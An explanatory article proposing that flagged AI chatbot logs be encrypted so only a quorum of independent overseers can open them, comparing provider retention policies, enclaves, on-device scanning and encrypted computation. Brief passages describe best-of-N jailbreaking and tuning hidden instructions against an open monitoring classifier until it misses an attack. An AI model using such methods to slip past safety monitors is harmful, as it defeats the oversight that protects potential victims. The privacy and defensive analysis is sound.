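# Threshold decryption of flagged chatbot logs: letting overseers open a conversation only by quorum

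## What misuse monitoring reads today and what a quorum would change

Threshold decryption splits a secret key among several people, so that a set number of them must act together to read the encrypted data. One proposed use is monitoring AI chatbots. The company that runs a chatbot has to look for people who use it to plan attacks or write malware, and today its staff can often read the conversations this search flags. Under the proposal, the company would store conversations encrypted, and people could read one only after several independent overseers agreed to open it. The question is whether the company could still catch misuse under this system.

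Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, more than email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot anyway, and over a third their finances.

### From a classifier to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest public account of ChatGPT's current misuse monitoring. OpenAI first screens conversations with automated tools: classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as threat or no threat), reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. When a tool detects signs of a violation, it flags the conversation as possible misuse.

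A flag may be wrong, so a person checks it by reading the log, the stored record of the user's prompts and the chatbot's responses. OpenAI's trained reviewers read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, because automated tools can detect a signal but miss the intent behind it. For example, a novelist and a would-be attacker may type the same sentence. One flag can therefore expose far more text than the sentence that triggered it.

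The reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it up for closer review or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI closes the account and may also ban the user's other accounts. The user can appeal. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users cannot always tell beforehand how much information a company would give the police. For *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), three evaluators graded the published policies of major US AI companies. They concluded that xAI names the types of information it may pass on but states no limit on the amount.

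The same company writes the rules, runs the classifiers, stores the log and chooses who reads it, from the first scan to any call to the police.

### How long the logs last and who may open them

OpenAI and Anthropic keep chats from personal accounts by default. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then permanently deletes them within 30 days unless security or legal obligations require it to keep them. It may also keep "temporary" chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also deletes chats within 30 days of the user deleting them. But if its automated systems flag a chat as a violation, it keeps the chat for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*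 A harmless chat flagged by mistake can therefore stay on file for up to two years.

Business customers get different terms. Many of them use OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for building a model into other software. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. These logs may contain prompts and responses as well as the classifiers' outputs. Customers can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request. They can also apply for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but does not change the API's other storage features. OpenAI has to approve each customer for either option, and as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* noted in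 August 2026, the ZDR controls do not apply to people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

ZDR also has exceptions. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI retains the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings. A broader exception, called "Safety Retention", lets OpenAI notify a particular customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for ZDR, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". For those models, OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a potential violation, and its reviewers may read it.

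Anthropic went further with its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has retained prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers those models, including for organisations that previously had ZDR. The list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* now runs from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to the 5.2 versions of November 2026. The company argues that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker submits hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless on its own. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular with customers but, in a risk report that Axios quoted, called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

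The same rule came with tighter limits on reading. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after a flag, and every access is recorded in a tamper-proof log. This is a serious internal control that addresses many of the same concerns as a quorum, but Anthropic still picks the reviewers and runs the process. As alternatives for business customers, OpenAI is working on Private Safety Processing and Anthropic on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, both of which can leave the stored text under the customer's control. In the meantime, Anthropic is offering some eligible customers temporary ZDR on its Fable models.

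A quorum would fit somewhere between these arrangements. It would have no use under strict ZDR, since there is no log to open. It would suit a provider that thinks it must keep logs but wants to be unable to read them alone.

### The contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

AI companies also have people read chats to improve their models. In September 2026 the journalist Joseph Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and, in some cases, whole conversations. According to Cox (2026), they rate and criticise the replies so that OpenAI can improve them, for example by making ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. One likely route is a summary of the user's "memories" that reviewers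 can see above the prompt. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says this summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, for users who switch on the setting that allows it.

The contractors' work is separate from misuse monitoring, though some people reacting to a quorum proposal would probably confuse the two. The contractors evaluate the model by rating its replies, and the conversations they read are not under suspicion. A misuse reviewer evaluates the user, opens a conversation because it was flagged, and must be able to trace it to an account, since the outcome may be a ban or a call to the police. OpenAI also lists the purposes separately. Authorised staff and service providers may access consumer content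 to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters, or to improve models, and users can opt out only of the last.

A quorum on flagged logs does not protect a second, readable copy in the queue for model improvement. To promise that people see only what the overseers open, a provider would have to require a quorum to open every log, flagged or not, and either stop reading chats to improve the model or read only those that users had volunteered. Customer support and legal work would need the same restrictions. A provider that promises less should describe the quorum as a limit on misuse review, not on human reading in general.

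### A lock that needs several keys

Public-key encryption uses two matching keys. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A chatbot provider's servers can therefore encrypt every log with the public key as it arrives, while the private key is stored somewhere else.

That leaves whoever holds the private key able to read everything. Key splitting deals with this by dividing the private key into shares and giving one to each key-holder, which can be a person or an organisation. A group with too few shares learns nothing about the key, whereas each strip of a torn-up password would reveal part of the password. The number of shares needed to decrypt is the quorum. In a "3 of 5" arrangement, any three of the five key-holders can decrypt together. Any three can also block decryption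 by refusing or being unreachable, since that leaves only two.

Each key-holder applies their share of the key to a single encrypted log and sends back the result, called a partial decryption. Three partial decryptions combine into the readable text of that log. The key-holders never need to reassemble the key, which would let whoever received it open every log from then on. The shares stay with their holders, and opening the next log requires three new partial decryptions.

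Threshold decryption takes a computer little time. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi*, a 2026 study of blockchain-based financial services, timed a scheme in which three of five regulators had to cooperate to decrypt a transaction. Over 30 trials, a joint decryption took under 200 milliseconds on average, most of it network traffic, and the one-time distribution of the keys took about half a second. A chatbot conversation is a different sort of data, but the delay in opening one would almost certainly come from the people who have to decide.

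### The proposal in six steps

1. Scan. A classifier checks the conversation as it takes place. It needs the readable text to do so, and so does the chatbot in order to reply.
2. Encrypt. The provider's server locks the log with the quorum's public key and deletes the readable copy.
3. Flag. If the classifier has found signs of misuse, the system attaches a flag to the outside of the locked log, perhaps with a category and a severity. Logs without a flag expire unread.
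4. Request. The provider asks for one particular log to be opened and gives its reasons.
5. Vote. A panel, meaning the people who judge whether to open a flagged conversation, considers the request. The panel may consist of the key-holders themselves or of other people whose decision the key-holders carry out. If the panel approves, at least a quorum of key-holders compute their partial decryptions.
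6. Release. Someone combines the partial decryptions, and the text goes to whoever is supposed to act on it. From here the process is much as it is now: dismissal, a ban, or a referral to the police.

The cryptography protects the conversation only from the second step to the fifth. The conversation is readable on the provider's machines during the scan, and there is no mathematical proof that the server deleted its copy afterwards. Once the text is released, the recipient can copy it.

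A quorum would also make it harder to judge intent and to review past requests together. OpenAI has people read flagged conversations because the flag alone is a poor guide to intent, but the panel would have to vote before anyone had read the conversation, with little more than the flag to go on. Anthropic keeps 30 days of data so that its classifiers can review many requests together, which they could not do if only a quorum could open the logs. The designers would have to keep some trace of each conversation outside the encrypted log, such as a score, or find a way for software to review the text without letting staff see it.

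Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's terms provide for a vote by outsiders. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a closely related system called CORDE. It runs the chatbot inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Before any of a user's data leaves the enclave, for the provider or for anyone else, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a tamper-evident log that the user can inspect. On a benchmark of agents that often call outside services, this added 0.44% to the time per task. However, the provider can take any data without anyone's consent as long as it leaves a record, and Shiina and colleagues assume that the risk of being caught by users will deter abuse. A quorum would require overseers to approve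 a disclosure before it happens, and could be used together with CORDE.

### Four adversaries

Whether any of this is worth the trouble depends on whom it is meant to stop.

A curious employee of the provider might want to look up an ex-partner or a celebrity. OpenAI restricts access to staff who need it and logs every access, which deters snooping and helps catch it later, but an employee with permission can still open the chat. A quorum would make the stored log unreadable to every employee, though an engineer who controls the scanning machines could still copy conversations before the server encrypts them.

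An outside intruder who breaks into the provider's systems and steals the stored logs gets encrypted files, and would also have to compromise several key-holders to read them. An intruder who reaches the live servers can read conversations as they arrive, but not older ones, provided that the readable copies have actually been deleted.

The proposal creates a new adversary, key-holders who collude. Any three of the five can agree in private to decrypt a log, and the decryption works as it would after a proper vote. They need a copy of the encrypted log, which ordinarily means help from the provider or a leak. A provider colluding with three key-holders is probably the worse case, because it already has all the logs.

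The last case is a state with legal power over the people involved. OpenAI promises to delete ChatGPT conversations within 30 days, with an exception for legal requirements, and it has had to explain to users what a court order in its dispute with *The New York Times* meant for their data. At present, a state can obtain a readable log by serving an order on one company. With a quorum, the same order would yield an encrypted log, and the state would also have to compel enough key-holders to decrypt it. That is easy if they all live under its jurisdiction but may be very hard otherwise. The state could also bypass the key-holders by ordering the provider to save a copy of future conversations before encrypting them.

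## Scanning conversations without showing them to provider staff

Because the chatbot and the classifier need readable text, a provider could copy a conversation before any quorum protects it. The text also passes through other systems, several of which OpenAI's API terms describe. OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to remove the transit encryption from requests to its US and EU addresses. The machines that run the model may keep an encrypted cache of the processed prompt for up to 24 hours, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). If a customer runs a long job in the background, OpenAI writes the response to disk for about ten minutes so the customer can collect it. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's operator receives data under its own retention rules. These practices have ordinary engineering reasons, but encrypting the final log does not protect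 the data in any of these places.

A provider could narrow the gap by promising to encrypt and delete, running the chatbot in an enclave, scanning on the user's device, or computing on encrypted data.

### A promise to encrypt and delete

The provider can simply promise to encrypt each log and delete the readable copy. This costs almost nothing, and ZDR already relies on a similar promise, but a dishonest engineer or an intruder could still read conversations on the live servers.

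An outside auditor could inspect the servers, but it is much easier to show that a log was encrypted than to show that nobody kept a second copy. *Auditor in a box*, a post by one of the developers of an enclave-based monitoring tool, calls this the difference between a positive commitment (this process runs as described) and a negative one (nobody runs another process elsewhere). It proposes giving an auditor access to the whole system and having them return periodically to check that the agreed process is still connected to the live product. This would probably catch a permanent secret archive, but it would be much less effective against an engineer who copied one conversation between visits.

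### Enclaves and remote attestation

The provider can instead run the chatbot and the classifier inside an enclave, which is designed to keep staff from reading the text. Remote attestation lets users confirm that the enclave exists and what it is running. The hardware signs evidence of which software the enclave has loaded, and the user's device checks that evidence before sending anything.

Meta already does this in WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a system for AI features, such as message summaries, that is meant to keep users' messages hidden from both Meta and WhatsApp. The system runs on confidential computing hardware from AMD and NVIDIA, according to Meta's technical white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026).

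For a chatbot whose logs only a quorum could open, attestation might work as follows:

1. Publish. The provider publishes the enclave's software, or shows it to independent reviewers, together with its measurement. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. Load. The chip loads the software into isolated memory and computes the measurement itself.
3. Make a key. The software generates a key pair inside the enclave and keeps the private key there.
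4. Sign. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the enclave's public key. The signature can be traced back to the chip maker.
5. Check. The user's app verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the published one. If either check fails, the app sends nothing.
6. Send. The app encrypts the user's message with the enclave's public key, so that only the software it has just checked can decrypt it.
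7. Process. Inside the enclave, the chatbot writes its reply, the classifier scans the conversation and the software encrypts the log with the quorum's public key. Only the encrypted reply, the encrypted log and any flag leave the enclave.

The last step, encrypting the log and discarding the readable copy, matters most for the quorum. Reviewers could read the code that does this, and users' devices could check that this code was running, so users would no longer have to rely on the provider's promise. If everything worked, nobody at the provider could read a conversation before the quorum opened it.

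The drawbacks are mostly operational. The provider has to run a large model on confidential hardware, and its engineers can no longer look at a live conversation when something breaks. As of September 2026, the largest providers did not offer this kind of confidential processing for their main models. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that Google sells confidential virtual machines but does not offer attested processing through the Vertex AI interface to its Gemini models. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such processing.

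The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that, with enclaves, preventing misuse may not require anyone to collect users' chats. (TEE, for trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.) Instead, every request would have to pass through access controls and safety filters, and attestation would show that these are in place. This suits requests that a filter can recognise and block immediately. It helps less when the filter is unsure about someone's intent or when misuse only shows up across many sessions, so a provider would want a log and a panel for those cases.

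### What attestation cannot rule out

An enclave can leak information through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. The provider is unusually well placed to exploit these because it owns the machine and can run it for months with measuring equipment attached. *Auditor in a box* acknowledges that the whole arrangement can be only as secure as current hardware allows. Even a perfect enclave would not hide from the provider which account sent a message, when it was sent, or roughly how long it was.

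A measurement taken at start-up also doesn't cover what happens later, when an attacker might exploit a bug to take over a program that was genuine when it loaded. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) addresses this with a monitor called EVOLVE, which runs inside the protected virtual machine alongside the AI software. EVOLVE records the user's input and authorises only the operation the user requested. While the software runs, EVOLVE checks what it writes to memory and certain jumps between parts of the program, and records any violation. The attestation can then cover what was executed as well as what was loaded.

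Software updates are probably a bigger everyday problem than exotic attacks. Providers change their chatbots often, and each change produces a new measurement that the user's app has to accept or refuse. If the app accepts whatever the provider has signed, the provider can sign a version that copies every conversation, and attestation will correctly show that this version is running. One protection is to publish every version in a permanent public record before it goes live, so that a malicious one leaves evidence. The provider could also need the key-holders' approval for each new version, which would give them control over changes to the software that creates the logs as well as over opening them. That would slow down urgent security fixes, and most key-holders could not judge the code without expert help. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk by Tetali, lists software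 updates among the challenges of building safety systems this way, along with appeals, incidents and deciding which components to trust. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, so the company is at least working on the problem.

Users also have to trust the chip maker. Their app accepts the report because the chip maker vouches for the signing key. If the chip maker lost control of its keys, or a government forced it to misuse them, an ordinary computer could pass as a genuine enclave. Meta's system uses hardware from two companies, so its users depend on both.

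The app that checks the report is also a weak point, because the provider usually writes it. A dishonest provider could make the app skip the check and still display a padlock. The problem is worse on a website, because the provider sends the code with each visit and could send one suspicious user a different version. Independent researchers would have to inspect both the app and the enclave, since very few users could inspect either.

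### Getting both sides to sign the monitoring rules

An enclave will run a classifier for political opinions as reliably as one for bioweapons. A user who knows that the software is a general-purpose text classifier still does not know what the provider has configured it to detect.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that the provider and the customer both sign a set of monitoring rules called a Plan. The Plan specifies the input data, the code and prompts that process it, and the output. An open-source language model then carries out the Plan inside an attested enclave. The enclave does not evaluate questions outside the agreed scope, and both parties must sign again to change it.

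*Auditor in a box* gives an example in which the customer's chat logs are encrypted with a key that only the enclave holds, so the provider can store them but cannot read them. When the provider submits a monitoring prompt, the enclave first compares it with the published monitoring policy and rejects it if it exceeds what the policy allows. If the prompt passes, the language model applies it to the chats. A fixed program then searches the result for personal information and applies a minimum group size, so that the output does not single out one person. The provider sees the result after a final check against the policy.

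The parties can restrict the output to a single bit, a yes or a no, so that one run cannot reveal more than that, however badly the model behaves. Repeated runs can reveal more, since the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. A plan therefore needs to limit both the number of questions the provider may ask and the length of each answer.

A customer flagged by mistake can submit further context or propose a follow-up question, which the enclave evaluates under prompts that both sides have signed. A dishonest customer might use appeals to learn what gets past the classifier. To discourage this, the enclave would record every appeal, accepted or rejected, in a public ledger, where a long series of failed attempts would stand out.

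A more serious weakness is that the model is open. It was chosen so that both parties could inspect it, but a misuser can also download a copy and privately try thousands of hidden instructions until one makes the classifier ignore an attack. A reader of *Auditor in a box* suggested using closed models instead, perhaps five from auditors in five countries, with at least three having to agree before any information gets out. This quorum of classifiers would make practice harder and limit what any one untrusted model could leak, but it would require running five models and finding five companies to supply them.

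*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) involves a similar choice. It uses an AI auditor in an enclave to answer questions about private data. The auditor can use a small open model that fits inside the enclave, or send part of the data to a stronger commercial model and trust the company that runs it. A chatbot provider could avoid sending the data out by running its own strongest model in the enclave, but outsiders would then have to trust a classifier they could not examine.

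Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring exists as a working prototype on commercial confidential hardware, though its developers say the public demo is not ready for regular use. Its signed Plan limits what software may look for, so it could work alongside a quorum, which limits when people may read. The enclave would produce a flag under agreed rules, consisting of one bit and a category, and the key-holders would decide whether that justified opening the log. A consumer service would also need someone to sign the Plan on behalf of millions of users, and the key-holders would be an obvious choice.

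### Scanning on the user's device

The classifier could also run on the user's phone or computer and send the provider only a flag. This adds little privacy for a chatbot that runs in the cloud, because the message still has to reach the provider's model. It makes sense only if the chatbot runs on the device too, or inside an enclave.

Small classifiers may be good enough for some of the scanning. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, tested two compact safety models on 416 actions that AI agents had proposed. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe actions a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect model. The model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.882. In the compressed form the researchers used, it would take up roughly 2.5 gigabytes, which a modern laptop could manage.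 The model with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for almost any phone, scored only 0.411. These figures are a rough guide, because some of the test data may have been in the models' training data and the models lacked some information about the agents' tools.

The bigger difficulty is that the user controls the device. Someone planning an attack can remove the scanner, feed it innocent text while sending something else, or study it until they find a way around it. A provider could try to lock the scanner down, but users would then have to trust software on their own phones that they cannot inspect or switch off.

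On-device software is better suited to users who want protection. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. A hospital could use it to remove patients' names before sending a prompt to the provider. The model does not detect misuse, but a conversation without names would do less harm if the wrong person read it.

### Computing on encrypted data

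Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer without decrypting anything. Only the holder of the private key can read the answer. If the whole chatbot ran this way, its servers would never handle a readable conversation, and users would not have to trust a chip maker.

Luo and colleagues applied it to a narrower task. Companies that use AI agents may want an outside security firm to check each action before the agent takes it, such as sending an email or changing a file, but the check could expose confidential business data to that firm. Their system, SealCall, works in three stages:

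1. Software on the user's side turns the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers, z, and encrypts it.
2. The security firm's server compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, p₁ to pₖ. It calculates the similarity z·pⱼ for each example and returns the results, still encrypted.
3. The user's side decrypts the similarities and takes the highest. If it reaches a set threshold, the action is treated as unsafe and blocked.

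On 1,252 proposed actions from public tests of AI agents, SealCall reached an F1 score of 0.840 and wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. Encryption did not cause these errors, since the decisions were the same with and without it in 760 comparisons. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, reached an F1 score of 0.913 on the same data, and its encrypted version was about four times as fast in the speed test.

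In a typical configuration with 16 unsafe examples, the encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds on one thread of a laptop-class processor. The same comparison took about 19 microseconds without encryption, so encryption made it roughly nine thousand times slower. Including the preparation on the user's side, a check took 0.663 seconds on average before any network delay, which many agents could tolerate.

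A separate test showed how much meaning software loses when it reduces a situation to a list of numbers. Luo and colleagues built 80 scenarios in which only the authorisation changed, for example who was allowed to receive a document. Each had a safe and an unsafe version in two wordings, and SealCall did not get all four right in any scenario. Judging a suspicious conversation often depends on this kind of detail.

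Checking a whole conversation, let alone writing one, would take far more computation. SealCall's encrypted step needs only about 4,000 multiplications, while a language model with a billion parameters, small by current standards, needs around a billion for each token (a word or part of a word). At SealCall's speed, each token would take about twelve hours. Better hardware and more efficient methods would cut this a great deal, and the more complicated operations inside a language model would add to it, but running ordinary chat under encryption is still a long way off.

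SealCall's encryption hides conversations only from the outside auditor, so a chatbot provider running the agent would still see the text. The user's side also holds the key and decides what to do with the result. That makes sense if the user wants protection from a misbehaving agent, but it is useless when the user is the suspect. Luo and colleagues also assume that the auditor's server follows the protocol, since a dishonest one could return a false score.

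A quorum could hold the key instead, but the key-holders would have to decrypt a score for every message, flagged or not, and check each time that the provider had sent a score and not the encrypted conversation. For now, enclaves are the only one of the four methods that could plausibly protect a cloud chatbot's text while the chatbot is using it.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for business customers

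OpenAI and Anthropic have developed a different approach for business customers. Software scans the conversations, the customer keeps control of the stored text, and the customer's own staff investigate anything suspicious.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) in August. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, such as repeated probing of the model's safeguards or attacks presented as routine research. When they find one, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, and may restrict the account on that basis. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate it in its own records. OpenAI's staff do not see flagged content unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal or an investigation.

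By November 2026 OpenAI's API terms listed two versions of Private Safety Processing. Under "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", customers must set up storage they control and meet additional technical requirements. "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly called "Eyes Off", is for customers from whom OpenAI has withdrawn ZDR for certain models. OpenAI keeps their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and excludes that content from human review unless the law requires otherwise. For at least some services, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review. The exception for possible child sexual abuse images applies to both versions.

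Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for stolen login credentials. Flags go directly to the customer. Many customers in regulated industries had told Anthropic that any human reviewer must be one of their own people, because strict rules govern who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports.

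EFS offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options. A customer that does not choose fully automated review presumably leaves some review to Anthropic. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storing and moving the data. Anthropic is rolling EFS out in phases, and businesses have to apply. The application page, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, gave autumn 2026 as the goal for broad availability.

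Eight members of a financial-sector security group helped Anthropic define what a large bank would need. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that the members wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could access, and when a person would be allowed to look. The table answers similar questions for each system and for a quorum.

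| System | Where content is stored | Who holds the keys | What signal leaves | Who may read a flagged log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with PSP | Infrastructure the customer controls | Customer | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI-managed infrastructure, encrypted | Customer, according to OpenAI's August preview | Category and severity to OpenAI, full alert to the customer | Customer from its own records, OpenAI staff only if the law requires it or the customer shares it |
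| EFS with all options on | Customer's own cloud account | Customer | Flag to the customer | Customer's own staff |
| Proposed quorum | Provider, encrypted | Several key-holders, each with a share | Flag, perhaps with category and severity | Whoever the approved request names |

The provider's software can still read the text when customers hold the keys. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from early September, pointed out that software written by the provider has to unlock the data to scan it, wherever the data is stored. At that time, neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit. OpenAI's terms now refer customers to a technical white paper on PSP. Whatever the design, customers need some assurance that the scanning software sends back only what the company says it does. An attested enclave with a limited output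 could provide that, and a signed Plan could also limit what the software looks for.

### When the customer is the misuser

Suppose a criminal steals a bank employee's password and uses the bank's account to write malware. PSP and EFS should both work well here. The bank wants to find the criminal, holds the complete logs and has a security team that can check what the employee was supposed to be doing. It can probably investigate better than the provider, and certainly better than a panel of outsiders with no knowledge of the bank.

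Now suppose the customer is a small company set up to write malware. Its staff receive the alert, which warns them that they have been noticed, and they also control the evidence. They can refuse to share it, and reports differ on whether they could delete it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* said that EFS would keep the 30-day storage requirement, while The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies. Even with a fixed retention period, a dishonest customer might tamper with records in its own cloud account unless the system could detect changes.

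OpenAI could still ban this company, but it would have to rely on the category and severity alone because it could not read the conversation. It could give the police little beyond the account details and the alert. An innocent company can clear its name by sharing its logs, but many innocent companies will say their logs are confidential, as a guilty one probably would, so the provider cannot treat a refusal as proof of guilt.

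Both providers deal with this by choosing which customers to admit, and OpenAI can also move a customer it is worried about to Safety Retention, which allows human review. These are reasonable precautions, but they make the privacy protection depend on the provider continuing to trust the customer. A quorum would handle the malware company better, because the provider would hold the encrypted log and the key-holders could open it without the company's consent, provided that the log was created honestly.

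Often the person misusing the model is one of the customer's own users, rather than the customer or an intruder. A company might build a writing assistant on a commercial model and offer it to the public. If a user triggers a flag, the company receives the alert and can read the conversation. The conversation is then private from OpenAI or Anthropic but not from the company that runs the app. Similarly, an employee's flagged conversation with an assistant at work goes to their employer, who may be the person they least want to read it.

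Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argued in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation to customers rather than removing it. In his description of OpenAI's approach, the provider holds the alert while the customer holds the case. A large bank can handle that work, but a five-person start-up may have nobody who knows how to investigate a suspected cyberattack.

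### Consumers

PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted, and EFS is for organisations. Extending either system to consumers without changes would not work because an individual has no security team to receive the alert. Someone using a chatbot to plan an attack would receive it themselves and hold the only keys to the evidence.

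OpenAI has said it wants stronger privacy for consumers too. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, its chief executive outlined plans, but not a finished design, for features that would keep users' data private even from OpenAI's employees, with exceptions for serious misuse (Altman, 2025). The exceptions are difficult because somebody has to be able to open the conversation when one applies. If OpenAI holds the key, only its own rules keep its employees out, but if the user holds it, they can block the exception by refusing to cooperate.

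The case for a quorum is strongest here because it gives the power to open a conversation to people who are neither the suspect nor the provider. A quorum system would still need an enclave or something similar to protect the text before encryption. Meta's use of enclaves in WhatsApp suggests that a consumer service can provide one for at least some AI features.

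## How threshold decryption works

After the software scans a conversation, it has to store the log in a form that the provider can create alone but only a quorum can open. Cryptographers have known how to do this for decades.

### Splitting a secret with a curve

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, this would take 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. Shamir's scheme avoids the padlocks by encoding the secret in a curve.

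Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. In general, t points determine a polynomial of degree t−1, which is a formula whose highest power of z is t−1. To split a secret among n people so that any t of them can recover it, a dealer builds a polynomial whose value at z = 0 is the secret and chooses the other coefficients at random. Each person gets one point on the curve. Any t people can reconstruct the curve and read off its value at zero. With only t−1 points, every possible secret fits exactly one curve, so all secrets remain equally likely no matter how much computing power is available.

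This only works exactly if the numbers wrap around at a fixed prime, like hours on a clock. "Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. With ordinary whole numbers, a share could reveal something about the secret, such as whether it is even.

For example, a 3-of-5 arrangement with the secret 7 could use the polynomial 7 + 3z + 3z², modulo 11. Key-holder 2's share is the value at z = 2, which is 7 + 6 + 12 = 25, or 3 modulo 11. The shares for key-holders 1 to 5 are 2, 3, 10, 1 and 9.

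Suppose key-holders 1, 3 and 4 want to recover the secret. They multiply each share by a number called a Lagrange coefficient and add up the results. The coefficients depend only on who takes part, so anyone can calculate them. Key-holder 1's coefficient is 3/(3−1) × 4/(4−1) = 2, and the same rule gives 9 for key-holder 3 and 1 for key-holder 4, modulo 11. The sum is 2×2 + 9×10 + 1×1 = 95, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, so the secret is 7.

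If only key-holders 1 and 3 pool their shares, they learn nothing about the secret. Their points fit the real polynomial, but they also fit 4 + 7z + 2z², which would make the secret 4. Each of the eleven possible secrets has one such polynomial.

Shamir suggested using his scheme in a machine that signs company cheques. Three executives insert their cards, and the machine rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. If a similar machine decrypted chat logs, whoever controlled it could keep the key.

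### Encrypting a log to the group

Threshold ElGamal avoids rebuilding the key. It combines Shamir's shares with an encryption method that Taher Elgamal published in 1985. The method relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy to raise a public number g to a secret power x, modulo a large prime, but no ordinary computer can work back from the result to x if the numbers are large enough.

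The group's secret key is x, which the key-holders hold only as shares, and its public key is h = gˣ. To store a log, the provider's server does the following:

1. It generates a new random key for this log alone and encrypts the conversation with it. For this it uses a symmetric cipher such as AES, in which the same key locks and unlocks the text.
2. It picks a random number r and calculates c = gʳ.
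3. It calculates a mask, hʳ, and multiplies the log key by it.
4. It stores the encrypted conversation, c and the masked log key, and deletes everything else.

Someone who knew x could recover the mask from c, because cˣ and hʳ both equal gʳˣ. Nobody knows x, so each key-holder instead raises c to the power of their own share, which gives a partial decryption. Whoever combines the partial decryptions raises each one to its Lagrange coefficient and multiplies the results. Multiplying powers of c adds their exponents, so this carries out Shamir's sum in the exponent and produces cˣ without anyone computing x.

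The key-holders handle one number per log and don't need to receive the conversation, even in encrypted form. Their answer for one log doesn't help decrypt any other, because the server picks a new r for each log.

A partial decryption never expires. If two of the five key-holders provide partial decryptions for a log and the rest then refuse, whoever collected those two needs only one more to open the log, even years later. The key-holders should therefore vote first and compute their partial decryptions only after a request has passed.

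### The calculation with small numbers

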